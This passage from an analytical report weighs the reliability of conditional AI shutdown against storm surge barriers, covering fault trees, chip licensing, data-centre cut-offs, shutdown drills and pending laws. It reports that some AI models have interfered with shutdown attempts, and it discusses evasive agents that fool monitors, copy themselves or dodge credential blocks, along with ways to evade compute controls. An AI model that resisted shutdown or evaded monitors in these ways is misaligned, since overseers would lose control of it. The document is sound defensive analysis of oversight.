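- A rival's model. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta also had incidents in which their models hacked other companies during security tests, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) recounts. Stopping OpenAI's models would not have removed the ability from the market.
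- An open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one without asking its developer.

Let c be the share of dangerous use that a shutdown covers, and m the share of the displaced use that finds another route. The share that continues is then

1 − c × (1 − m)

If a shutdown covers 70% of the use and nobody switches, 30% continues. If half of the displaced users switch, 65% continues, so the shutdown stops only about a third of the use. But switching takes time and skill, and casual users may not bother.

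Whether a customer's switch to a rival model counts as a leak depends on the hazard. If the hazard is one misbehaving model, customers who move to a safer rival are no longer in danger from it, and having that rival available makes the shutdown easier to bear. But switching defeats the purpose of the shutdown if the hazard is what people do with the model. A designer who wants to estimate m therefore has to say which hazard the shutdown is for.

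### The open-weight gap

The AI Kill Switch Act would not close the last of these routes. In an interview on 6 August 2026, Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. Once companies put a model on the internet, he said, people download it and change whatever they want, so working with the companies cannot fix it. Lieu also said that the sponsors have not ruled out including these models in an alert system later.

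Lieu is right about downloaded copies. Ansari adds that nobody can patch them either, and that users can remove or forge the data showing where a model came from. The gap will matter more as open-weight models improve. At the time of the interview, Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were quickly catching up with the leading American models, and officials and AI companies were debating whether to restrict them.

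The explanation is less convincing for copies that run on a commercial service. Many users of open-weight models rent access from a host because they lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. A host can stop offering a model, just as a developer can. Extending the bill to large hosts would leave private copies running, but it would still be a considerable improvement for hazards proportional to use.

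Governments could also act earlier by restricting the release of dangerous open-weight models. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to this. But a restriction can't help with models that are already public, and it would deprive researchers and small companies of models they can study, adapt and run cheaply. If only one country restricted releases, developers elsewhere could still publish their models.

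### Turning off the data centre

If stopping the service is not enough, the operator can cut power to the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this in an emergency. The operator can unplug the whole data centre from its main and backup power, which outsiders can probably confirm from its power use or with thermal imaging. Or the operator can unplug only the AI chips, which outsiders can check using inspectors or cameras. The second method is better if the building also houses important services unrelated to AI.

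Both methods require knowing where the AI is running. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but they are not sure anyone could stop one that has spread to large numbers of personal computers. For that case, they mention measures such as turning off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These would themselves be disasters, so it is much better to stop an AI before it spreads.

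They also assess 35 measures that governments could prepare for a wider halt. By their ratings, 15 face no technological hurdles, 12 need significant effort, and eight have no working prototype. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and monitoring them continuously are in the first group. Most of the measures without a prototype depend on new hardware or on software that would be hard to make secure. The ratings cover only the technology, so a government could find data-centre inspections easy to carry out but impossible to agree on with its rivals.

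Data-centre controls work best while dangerous AI needs thousands of chips in one place, and that may not last. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models, but it leaves no single machine or building to switch off. A developer could also split a large training run to stay under a reporting limit. In theory, someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, as 58 smaller runs.

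Software can help find hidden training. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against the people it would have to catch, who would be disguising their work.

### Chips that need a licence

A control inside the chip would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for this. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would go through the same steps:

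1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance of computing.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls, and the chip no longer calculates correctly.

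The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The Oosterschelde barrier works the opposite way: its gates stay up until someone or something lowers them. A fault in the barrier's controls can leave it open during a storm, whereas a fault in the licensing system would eventually shut down chips that were being used legitimately.

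To guard against such false closures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. But this also makes the gate slow to close. If a licence lasts three days, a chip that has just renewed it could run for three more days after the issuer decides to stop it. That is fast enough for a training run that takes months, but someone would still need to unplug the machine to stop an agent that can do serious damage within an hour.

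The extra circuits would take up little space, with ten thousand blocks occupying about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Time is the bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. Older chips would keep working without a licence during those five and a half to eight years.

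A simpler version could arrive sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. It cites an estimate that this would take less than a year. The basic idea has a precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later. However, the paper rates the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low, and forged licences are a particular risk. The firmware version would be adequate for companies that mostly want to comply, but much less so for a government or criminal group trying to avoid control.

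The licensing keys would also be a source of common-cause failure. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that relied on them. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

That last precaution also addresses part of the political objection. Whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, and Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable. Shared control would make abuse harder, but if a licence needed everyone's approval, it would also make a shutdown easier, since any one party could withhold approval. If a majority were enough, no single country could force a shutdown, so a country that wanted one might not get it. Nobody has worked out such an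 arrangement in detail, and doing so seems at least as difficult as the engineering.

### A hazard that reacts to the gate

The biggest difference between an AI hazard and a storm is that users, developers and AI agents can learn from one shutdown how to get past the next, while the sea does not adapt to a barrier. A closed barrier does raise the water in front of it slightly, but engineers can calculate this effect.

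Users can switch to the other services and models described above, and after one shutdown they may keep an alternative ready for the next. If a rule limits the computing used to train any model a developer sells, the developer could train a larger model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. The developer could also give the finished model more computing time for each answer, which can increase its abilities without further training.

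An AI agent may also react to being shut down, and in experiments some models have interfered with the attempt. This does not mean today's models could defeat a well-designed shutdown, but according to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

Reliability figures are harder to use against a hazard that reacts. Suppose a company can close nine routes with 99.9% reliability and a tenth with 50%. The average is about 95%, but an agent or attacker who knows the weak route will always use it, so the shutdown will work only half the time. Reliability can also drop overnight, without any part wearing out, because someone has discovered a flaw.

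The company therefore needs people who look for ways around the shutdown. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have patches. Petrie's chip design is also meant to withstand an intelligent opponent, who would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

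The stopping mechanism should also be out of the agent's reach. MuleSoft says its kill switch holds even if an agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is sensible, but it cannot stop an agent that has stolen other credentials or found a service that does not check them. An agent that can change the shutdown software might disable it before anyone gives the order. The company should run that software on separate machines, under accounts that no agent can use, and make sure its staff can still cut the power by hand.

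## Estimating whether the gate will close when needed

The probability of failure on demand is the share of ordered closures that would fail over a long run. For a storm surge barrier that run would take centuries, so engineers estimate the probability from the possible causes of failure, such as a pump not starting, a program crashing or a gate jamming. Their estimates for the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam have ranged from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

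### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the failure that engineers want to avoid and works back through its causes, until it reaches events whose probability somebody knows or can guess. Two kinds of connection join the causes. With an OR connection, any one cause is enough. With an AND connection, all the causes have to occur together. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, then

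OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small

AND: p × q

*Evaluating Constant Failure Rates in Storm Surge Barriers* (Epema, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives an example with two sets of doors, one behind the other. Each set has two doors and fails if either door fails. If each door fails with probability P, the probability of failure is about 2P for one set and 4P² for both. When P is 1%, one set fails about 2% of the time and both fail about 0.04% of the time.

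The oldest Dutch storm surge barrier, on the Hollandsche IJssel, uses the same idea. Its designers planned two gates, one behind the other, that could drop under their own weight if the power failed, and argued that this would be as reliable as a dam with a shipping lock. But according to Mooyaart's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), the barrier opened in 1958 and did not get its second gate until 1976, so for 18 years it lacked the backup on which the argument depended.

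A real barrier has many more branches. Here is a small invented tree for a failure on demand:

| Branch | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The mains supply fails (5%) and so does the generator (2%) | 0.10% |
| Software | The control program fails (2%) and operators do not take over in time (10%) | 0.20% |
| Machinery | A moving part jams (2%) and the crew cannot free it in time (20%) | 0.40% |
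| Pumps | Both of two identical pumps fail (3% each) | 0.09% |
| Any of these | | 0.79% |

Human error appears in two of the branches, where people fail to rescue the closure after something else has gone wrong. Forecast error belongs one level higher, in a tree for the gate being open during a dangerous surge. That tree has two main branches: the closure is missed because the forecast was too low, or the gate fails to close on demand.

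The last branch is the weak point in this table, because its figure is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Identical pumps share a design and a maintenance crew, and often a room. Engineers therefore add common-cause failure to the tree as a separate event. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, they assume that a fixed share of each part's failures also disables its duplicate. If that share is 10%, the pumps fail together from a shared cause 0.3% of the time and by coincidence another 0.07% of the time (2.7% × 2.7%). This raises the branch's failure probability from 0.09% to 0.37%, and the whole tree's from about 0.8% to 1.1%.

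A third identical pump would reduce the branch's probability only to 0.30%, because the shared cause would disable it too. A different kind of pump in another room would probably help more.

### The Maeslant barrier: from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100

Closing the Maeslant barrier takes many steps. The two gates float out of their docks, electric motors push them into the channel, and the gates take in water until they sink to the bed. In some storms they have to float again to let river water out, and then close again. A fault in any step can make the closure fail.

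The design requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 closures, so the builders automated the whole procedure. Soon after they delivered the barrier, experts within Rijkswaterstaat said it did not meet the requirement. In 2003, a new analysis by the firm NRG put the failure probability at about 1 in 10, a hundred times the allowed maximum.

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. The designers had estimated a single failure probability for all the software, whereas NRG estimated one for each task the software performs. Even the lowest probability NRG could assign to one task was higher than the designers' figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed that an organisation with very high safety standards would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up. Much of the gap therefore came from the assumptions in the estimate, and inspecting the steel more closely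 would not have revealed it.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but could not reach 1 in 1,000, so it considered a weaker requirement. A 2006 study found that a requirement of 1 in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 km of dikes. Rijkswaterstaat adopted the 1 in 100 requirement, which is now in Dutch water law. The decision was reasonable, but it means the legal standard partly reflects what engineers thought this barrier could achieve.

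To meet even the weaker requirement, Rijkswaterstaat made two large changes. It introduced formal procedures for people to repair or work around faults during a closure, and it began planning maintenance according to risk. The first change partly reversed the automation by letting people correct the software's mistakes. In the fault tree, "the software fails" became "the software fails and nobody fixes it in time", which is much less likely.

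The barrier has still had trouble meeting the standard. Regular assessments have often put the failure probability above 1 in 100, and Rijkswaterstaat has added a second way of controlling the ballast system, which moves water in and out of the gates. Rijkswaterstaat's own reliability experts say the analysis misses important kinds of failure and is not good enough to validate. It takes up more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, and Mooyaart considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt.

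The figure of 1 in 100 is thus a legal limit and a rough estimate, which nobody has measured. If the barrier has to close once every ten years, a failure rate of 1 in 100 implies one failed closure in about 1,000 years.

### Which failures cause floods

A failed closure causes a flood only if the storm is severe enough. *Storm surge barrier performance* (Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often failed closures would flood Rotterdam and compares this with other ways the barrier could fail to protect the city.

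They began with a simple formula for how often the sea exceeds a height of h metres above mean sea level:

yearly frequency = 10^(−(h − 2.1) / 0.75)

Each 75 cm increase in sea level is ten times rarer. The sea passes 3 m, the threshold for closing the barrier, about six times a century. It passes 3.6 m, the level at which Rotterdam's other flood defences are expected to fail according to the study, once a century. If one closure in 100 fails, a failed closure will coincide with a sea level above 3.6 m about once in 10,000 years.

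The researchers then ran a simulation with 100 million random combinations of surge, tide, river flow and other conditions. They repeated it for an improved barrier that fails only once in 1,000 closures. The results, as floods per million years, were roughly these:

| Cause of the flood | 1 failure in 100 closures | 1 failure in 1,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier fails to close | 100 | 10 |
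| River water builds up behind the closed barrier | 20 | 20 |
| The forecast is too low and the barrier stays open | 10 | 10 |
| The structure collapses | 2 | 2 |
| All causes (from unrounded figures) | 140 | 42 |

Failure to close causes about 70% of the floods. Structural failure causes far fewer, and water flowing over the top of the barrier causes almost none. A stronger or higher barrier would therefore do little to reduce flooding in Rotterdam at present. Improving the closing procedure would do much more, but a tenfold improvement would reduce flooding only about threefold, because river water would then be the largest cause.

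The ranking depends on the 1 in 100 probability of failure to close, which Mooyaart and colleagues took from the law, but failure to close would remain the largest cause unless its true probability were below about 1 in 500. If the true probability were still 1 in 10, Rotterdam could expect a flood about once in 1,000 years.

### What the analysis leaves out

Leaving a cause out of a fault tree effectively gives it a probability of zero. In another Delft master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) looked for such missing causes at the Maeslant barrier.

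Waasdorp asked how each part and step of a closure could go wrong, and screened a list of outside hazards. This produced 58 candidate problems, including a pandemic that leaves too few staff, a ship in the way, the loss of knowledge from one generation of staff to the next, and shared faults in backup systems. Waasdorp then removed events far less likely than 1 in 100 per closure and events too hard to quantify, and merged many of the others, which left three broad problems.

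Removing the rare events makes the task manageable, but Waasdorp acknowledges that the omitted events can add up. Thirty independent events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each would together add about 3 percentage points to the probability of failure, three times the legal limit.

#### Events that nobody has counted properly

The first problem is that the analysis omits or underestimates some events. Four of the nine experts Waasdorp approached took part in two rounds of questions. Together they listed 36 events and estimated how much each would increase the baseline failure probability of 1%. Their middle estimates averaged an increase of 5% per event, which would raise the probability from 1% to 1.05%.

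The experts worried most about the storm itself. The barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one it must be able to withstand, and the official analysis assumes that its failure probability is the same in every storm. On average, the experts thought that storm conditions would raise the baseline failure probability by 20%. One put the upper limit at 100%, which would double it.

Waasdorp combined all 36 events and calculated a failure probability of 31% to 34%. This is far too high because the formula counts the 1% baseline once for each event. It would give 30% even if every expert had said the events added nothing. Adding the increases to a single baseline gives about 3%. That may overstate what the experts believed, since several of their events overlap, but it is still three times the legal limit.

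#### People who may not manage the repair

The second problem is how the estimate accounts for human repairs, which help bring it down to 1 in 100. Rijkswaterstaat calculates the repairs' chance of success with a model based on a handbook of human error for nuclear power plants, and nobody has checked the figures against the performance of the barrier's own operators.

Waasdorp used the same handbook to compare levels of training. For a decision under time pressure, for example, the assumed error rate is 1% for highly trained operators, 10% for ordinary ones and 30% for badly trained ones. Good training reduced the failure probability from a baseline of 1% with ordinary training to 0.4%, and bad training increased it to 9%.

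The range is probably too wide, because the calculation scales the entire 1% up or down with human error, as if no closure ever failed for purely mechanical reasons. Training still plausibly matters a great deal, since a repair procedure is of little use if the crew cannot carry it out under pressure.

#### Parts that wear out

The third problem is ageing. Fault trees for Dutch barriers generally assume that a part fails at a constant rate, because maintenance should replace it before it wears out. For some worn parts of the Maeslant barrier, experts already recalculate the rate every year. Waasdorp could not estimate the overall effect of ageing, because there are no usable data on the lifetimes of parts. Epema tested the constant-rate assumption with component records from the Oosterschelde barrier and did not reach a definitive answer either.

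Maintenance can also introduce faults. In one case a crew serviced a water pump at the Maeslant barrier but did not check afterwards that it worked, and nobody noticed the fault until the pump was needed. How long such a fault stays hidden depends on how often staff test the equipment.

Waasdorp concludes that the omitted events could raise the failure probability tenfold or cut it by up to half, and describes these estimates as indicative. Given the problems with the calculations, neither figure deserves much weight. The best-supported finding is that the official estimate is more uncertain than it looks when given as a single number. The fault tree even gives some parts a failure probability of exactly zero. Waasdorp recommends building a new, simpler model from scratch, which seems sensible if the people responsible for the present one cannot properly check it.

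### Why a clean record proves little

Besides the fault tree, another source of evidence is how barriers have performed. Mooyaart and colleagues write that there have been no reported failures of storm surge barriers so far. This is reassuring, but much less than it sounds, because barriers close so rarely.

If a barrier fails with probability p per closure, the chance of n closures in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

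p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Closures without a failure | The failure probability could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Oosterschelde barrier's 26 closures up to January 2018 could not, on their own, rule out a failure probability of 11%. Showing that a barrier meets the standard of 1 in 100 takes about 300 closures without a failure, which would take 300 years at one closure a year and 3,000 years at one every ten years. Even a barrier with a 1 in 10 chance of failing at each closure, as NRG estimated for the Maeslant barrier in 2003, would have a 35% chance of getting through its first ten closures without a failure.

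Engineers can combine the closure record with the fault tree's estimate. Suppose they count the tree's estimate of 1 in 100 as one failure in 100 closures. After 40 real closures without a failure, the total is one failure in 140, and the estimate falls from 1% to 0.7%. If one of the 40 had failed, the estimate would have risen to 1.4%. Either way, the result still depends mostly on the original estimate.

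Engineers use fault trees despite their limitations because pumps, motors and switches run far more often than the whole barrier closes, so there is more evidence about their reliability. A fault tree combines that evidence into an estimate for the barrier, which is sound only if the tree's structure is right.

### The same calculation for an AI shutdown

A conditional AI shutdown also consists of steps that all have to work. Someone or something has to detect the hazard, people or software have to decide to stop it, and the mechanism has to stop every copy of the system. The chance of success is

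P(detect) × P(decide, once detected) × P(stop every copy, once decided)

If the three steps have assumed success probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the shutdown succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68% of cases. It fails almost one time in three, although none of the steps looks especially unreliable. Most of these failures are missed closures, since failure on demand is only the 5% failure rate of the last step.

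The next table shows how far an improvement in one step would raise the overall success rate from 68%.

| Step | Assumed value | Success if the step fails half as often | Success if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.80 | 77% | 86% |
| Decide | 0.90 | 72% | 76% |
| Stop every copy | 0.95 | 70% | 72% |

Improving detection would help most, mainly because it has the most room to improve. A law or company that improved only the off switch could raise the success rate to 72% at most.

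Which step to improve first also depends on cost. Birnbaum importance, a measure from reliability engineering, is a system's chance of working when one part works minus its chance when that part fails. Here it is 0.86 for detecting, 0.76 for deciding and 0.72 for stopping, so an extra percentage point of reliability helps nearly the same amount in each step. If clearer rules for deciding are much cheaper than better monitors, a company should start with the rules, even though detection is the weakest step.

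To match the Maeslant standard, the three steps together could fail no more than once in 100 attempts. If they were equally reliable, each could fail only once in about 300 attempts, and showing that would take around 900 trials per step without a failure.

AI developers have an advantage over barrier operators because they can stage hundreds of incidents instead of waiting for real ones. But the incidents have to differ from one another. In Anthropic's test of its monitors, 28 of the 40 simulated attacks had the same outcome in all ten runs (eight were always caught and 20 were always missed), so for judging how the monitors would do against a new attack, the test was closer to 40 trials than to 400.

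Those results imply an average detection rate between 23% and 47%, depending on how the monitors did on the other 12 attacks. With the same assumed values for deciding and stopping, the whole shutdown would succeed against 20% to 40% of such attacks. Only detection has been measured, and a reliability figure for a complete shutdown would need results for all three steps on the same kind of incident.

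### When AI models do the monitoring

The multiplication is correct only if the second and third values apply to the cases that got through the earlier steps. A company is more likely to measure each step separately, for example by testing its monitors on staged attacks, its staff in drills and its off switch on agents that do not resist. Separate measurements would be fine if the steps were independent, but their independence is doubtful for several reasons when the monitors are AI models.

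If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may have the same blind spots, so the monitor may classify a plan as harmless because the agent did. The people who decide whether to shut the agent down often rely on the monitor's report and the same logs, so an agent that misleads the monitor may mislead them too. A slow decision also gives the agent more time to copy itself, which makes the last step, shutting it down, harder.

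Dependence between the steps does not always lower the overall success rate. If the same difficult incidents cause all three steps to fail, the failures overlap, and the overall rate can even be higher than if the steps failed independently. But that rate does not show which incidents get through.

In a hypothetical case, nine incidents in ten are ordinary errors, and in the tenth an agent actively evades its controls. The three steps work with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 against the evasive agent, and about 0.86, 0.94 and 1 against ordinary errors. The averages are still 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The shutdown succeeds in 73% of all incidents, slightly more than before, but in only 7.5% of those involving the evasive agent.

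Dependence clearly reduces the value of backups. A company whose monitor misses 20% of incidents might add a second, equally good one. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 4%, and the success rate of the whole shutdown would rise from 68% to 82%. If half of each monitor's misses had a shared cause, both would miss about 11%, and the success rate would rise only to 76%. As with the identical pumps, a different kind of backup helps more than another copy. Examples include a model from another developer or a simple rule that stops any agent that tries to reach a forbidden network.

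A company should also estimate the three steps separately for agents that try to evade them. If it has no good evidence about such agents, it should not substitute the average for ordinary incidents.

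## Testing a gate that is rarely used

The failure probabilities in a fault tree depend partly on how often someone tests the parts. A pump that breaks in April will still be broken during a November storm if nobody has tried to start it since. The Oosterschelde barrier has to close only about once a year, so its staff also close it in calm weather to find such faults early. AI companies can test their shutdown measures similarly, but would probably have to do so far more often, because their systems change faster than a barrier does.

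### Trial closures on the Oosterschelde

Rijkswaterstaat holds trial closures several times a year. It holds them at the turn of the tide, when little water is moving through the openings, to avoid disturbing the estuary. Staff also check the control system, the electrical installations and the emergency closure system. They do most of this work between April and September, outside the storm season.

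These checks matter most for the emergency system. Nobody has ever needed it in a storm, so tests are the only evidence that it works.

The team also practises its written instructions for faults such as a stuck gate. Real closures provide experience that rehearsals cannot, and Walraven, the Rijkswaterstaat adviser, calls them "an ideal moment to train and gain experience under storm conditions". But closures are rare, so an operator who is off duty for one storm may wait a year for the next.

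### Monthly and full-tide tests on the Thames

The Thames Barrier closes once a month for maintenance and tests, according to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*. Seven of the eight tests planned for March to October 2026 were to close the river for two and a half hours each. The eighth, on Sunday 11 October, was to last ten hours. This was probably the annual test. *Thames Barrier Annual Closure Sunday 27 September* describes that test in an earlier year as running over a full tidal cycle, which means the gates have to hold back a whole high tide.

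The Environment Agency's *Reflections on the Thames Barrier in winter* (2015) explains that the annual test concludes the summer maintenance programme. This order is sensible because the test can reveal a maintenance mistake before the winter storms.

Tests get in the way of ships, so the port announces them in advance. *Woolwich Reach* (July 2025), a Port of London Authority notice, covers the monthly closures from November to April. Staff also sometimes close single gates, which leaves the other openings free for ships.

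The Environment Agency may cancel a test in a month when it has already closed the barrier against a flood, so in effect it counts a real closure as a test. By 17 November 2025 it had closed the barrier 221 times for flood defence since 1982, or about five times a year. If none of those closures failed, the failure probability per closure is below about 1.3% at 95% confidence. Another 500 successful monthly tests in that time would lower the limit to about 0.4%, but only if a test were as demanding as a storm.

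### How long a fault stays hidden

A seized motor that matters only during a closure can go unnoticed until the next test or storm. Engineers call this a hidden fault. Other faults are obvious at once, such as a gate dropping on a calm day.

Let r be the number of hidden faults that arise per year, and T the time between tests in years. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the staff find it. The share of the time during which the gate is unavailable is therefore about

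r × T / 2

If r is 0.02, or one fault in 50 years, yearly tests leave the gate unavailable 1% of the time and quarterly tests 0.25%. If a barrier may fail only once in 100 closures, hidden faults alone would account for all the permitted failures under yearly testing. The formula assumes that r × T is small, that a test finds every fault and that repairs take no time.

The date of the test matters as well as the interval. With yearly tests, the chance of a hidden fault rises from zero just after a test to 2% just before the next one. A storm season from October to April covers half the year. If the staff test on 1 October, the gate is unavailable for 0.5% of the season on average. If they test on 1 April, the figure is 1.5% for the same amount of work.

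Staggering the tests helps when one system backs up another. Suppose the main controls and the emergency system each develop hidden faults independently at a rate of 0.02 a year. If the staff test both on the same day each year, both are out of order at the same time about 0.013% of the time. Testing them six months apart reduces this to about 0.008% and makes it less likely that one tired crew makes the same mistake on both.

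### What a calm-water test leaves out

Some faults do not show up in a test, however often staff repeat it. In an invented example, quarterly tests find 80% of hidden faults, and the rest stay hidden until the overhaul that takes place every ten years. With r still at 0.02, the faults that the tests can find make the gate unavailable 0.2% of the time, and the others make it unavailable 2% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce the total only from 2.2% to about 2.1%, so the barrier needs a different test that can find the remaining faults.

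A planned trial closure also leaves out much of what people have to do. IPLO's *Werkwijze bepalen kans op niet sluiten per sluitvraag met scoretabellen*, guidance from a Dutch government information service, splits the probability that a flood defence fails to close into four parts: alerting, mobilising the crew, operating the controls and technical failure. The assessor gives each part a score E, which stands for a probability of 10^(−E), and adds the four probabilities.

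Scores of 2, 2, 2.5 and 3, for example, give risks of 1%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, or about 2.4% in total. Alerting and mobilising account for more than four-fifths of that total. A trial closure tests only operation and technology if the crew has known the date for weeks and is already on site.

Testing can also cause faults. It wears moving parts, and a crew may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards. If each test has a 0.1% chance of leaving a fault that lasts until the next test, the gate is unavailable for an extra 0.1% of the time on average, whether the tests are yearly or weekly.

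A test may put the gate out of service for a while, too. If each test takes a time s, in years, the total unavailability is r × T / 2 + s / T, which is lowest when

T = √(2 × s / r)

With r at 0.02 and one day out of service per test, the best interval is about six months. Barrier engineers can largely avoid the risk from this downtime by doing the longer jobs in summer, but AI operators can't because AI incidents have no season.

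Trial closures still don't reproduce the conditions of a storm. When the sea peaked during storm Corrie, it stood more than 2 m above the usual level inside the estuary, and the gates had to withstand that difference as well as the waves. At the turn of the tide, the water levels on either side hardly differ, so a gate that jams only under heavy pressure would pass every such trial. The Thames Barrier's full-tide test covers part of this gap, but an ordinary high tide brings no surge and may bring no waves. For the rest, engineers have to rely on calculations, scale models and the few real closures.

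### Shutdown drills and testing duties for AI

Several governments have rules or guidance on testing AI models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the European Union's code of practice commits developers to evaluate their models at trigger points, such as an amount of training computation. New York's RAISE Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require large developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities. A developer could run all these evaluations without ever testing whether it can turn a model off.

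In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines on emergency response for generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare before an emergency and assess their own response afterward. Shutdown drills would fit well into that preparation, but Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for emergency preparedness underdeveloped.

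Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch.

#### The Kill Switch Act has no periodic test

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to shut a model down, but it would not require periodic tests of that ability. Its only audit would come after a shutdown order. Officials would also have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems. These could recommend drills, but the drills would be voluntary.

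The bill does not count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This rule rightly protects a company that finds in a drill that its off switch is broken and repairs it. Read literally, the rule might also protect a company that never held a drill, discovered the defect when the government ordered a shutdown, and took four weeks to fix it. Congress could prevent this by excusing only defects that a company finds in a test.

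Because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, a company would not have to report a model that sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill. The exclusion avoids discouraging drills, but the government might never learn of the most important results. A separate, confidential report on drills would be better.

#### What "verified" could mean in California

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required frontier developers to implement shutdown capabilities, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and revived the idea in his September 2026 order.

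The November recommendations call for "verified" shutdown protocols, but the Governor of California's summary does not define the word. An auditor could verify a protocol by reading it or by watching the company stop a model, but reading it would not reveal a hidden fault.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Lawmakers could use both laws to require a test shutdown witnessed by an independent auditor, for instance once a year.

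#### What the companies test

According to Axios, Anthropic focuses on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage rather than on automatic shutdown. OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a procedure would rarely run, like the Oosterschelde's emergency system, so OpenAI would need to test whether it worked. Companies may well hold drills they don't publish, but outsiders cannot give them credit for those.

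### How often to test an AI shutdown

A barrier's gates stay much the same for decades, but an AI company constantly changes its software and adds data centres, tools and accounts. Any of these changes can create a route that the shutdown does not cover, so hidden faults probably arise much more often than in a barrier.

Nobody has published a rate, so the table compares the barrier example with an assumed rate of one hidden fault a year. At the higher rate, r × T is not small, so the figures come from the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

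| Rate of hidden faults | Yearly tests | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 years | 1% | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| One a year | 37% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

If a shutdown mechanism developed one fault a year and the company tested it once a year, the mechanism would be broken more than a third of the time. Getting that down to 1% would take weekly tests, which are realistic only if software runs most of them and each one shuts down very little.

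Frequent tests also produce evidence quickly. Showing that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100 takes 300 successes in a row, which a company could collect in ten months by stopping one small workload every day. But the evidence would apply only to stopping small workloads.

Designers can also reduce the number of faults that stay hidden. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a faster version of chip licensing, in which each chip needs a new message every minute. If the message system breaks, the chips stop and everyone notices. A chip that keeps running without the message would still have a hidden fault, but staff could find it by withholding the message from a few chips at a time.

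### A test programme in five steps

A company can start with a conversation and work up to an unannounced drill, fixing the problems each step reveals before moving on. It should not shut down its main service as the first test, and it should write down the limits for passing beforehand, because a slow shutdown is tempting to accept once it has happened.

| Step | What to measure | What counts as failure | What it disrupts |
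|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Table exercise | Time to identify who decides, who can stop the system and which services depend on it | Nobody knows one of these, or a contact does not answer | A few hours of staff time |
| 2. Stop one workload | Time until the last process stops; share stopped; time to resume | More processes still running at the time limit than the hazard allows, or a run that cannot resume | One team's work |
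| 3. Stop one region | Time until the model stops answering the region's users; share of requests stopped; recovery of local services | The model answers those users from another region, or a critical service does not recover | Users in the region |
| 4. Move to an older model | Time to switch; share of traffic moved; share of dependent services working after an hour | A critical service stops, or produces wrong results that nobody notices | Quality of service for everyone moved |
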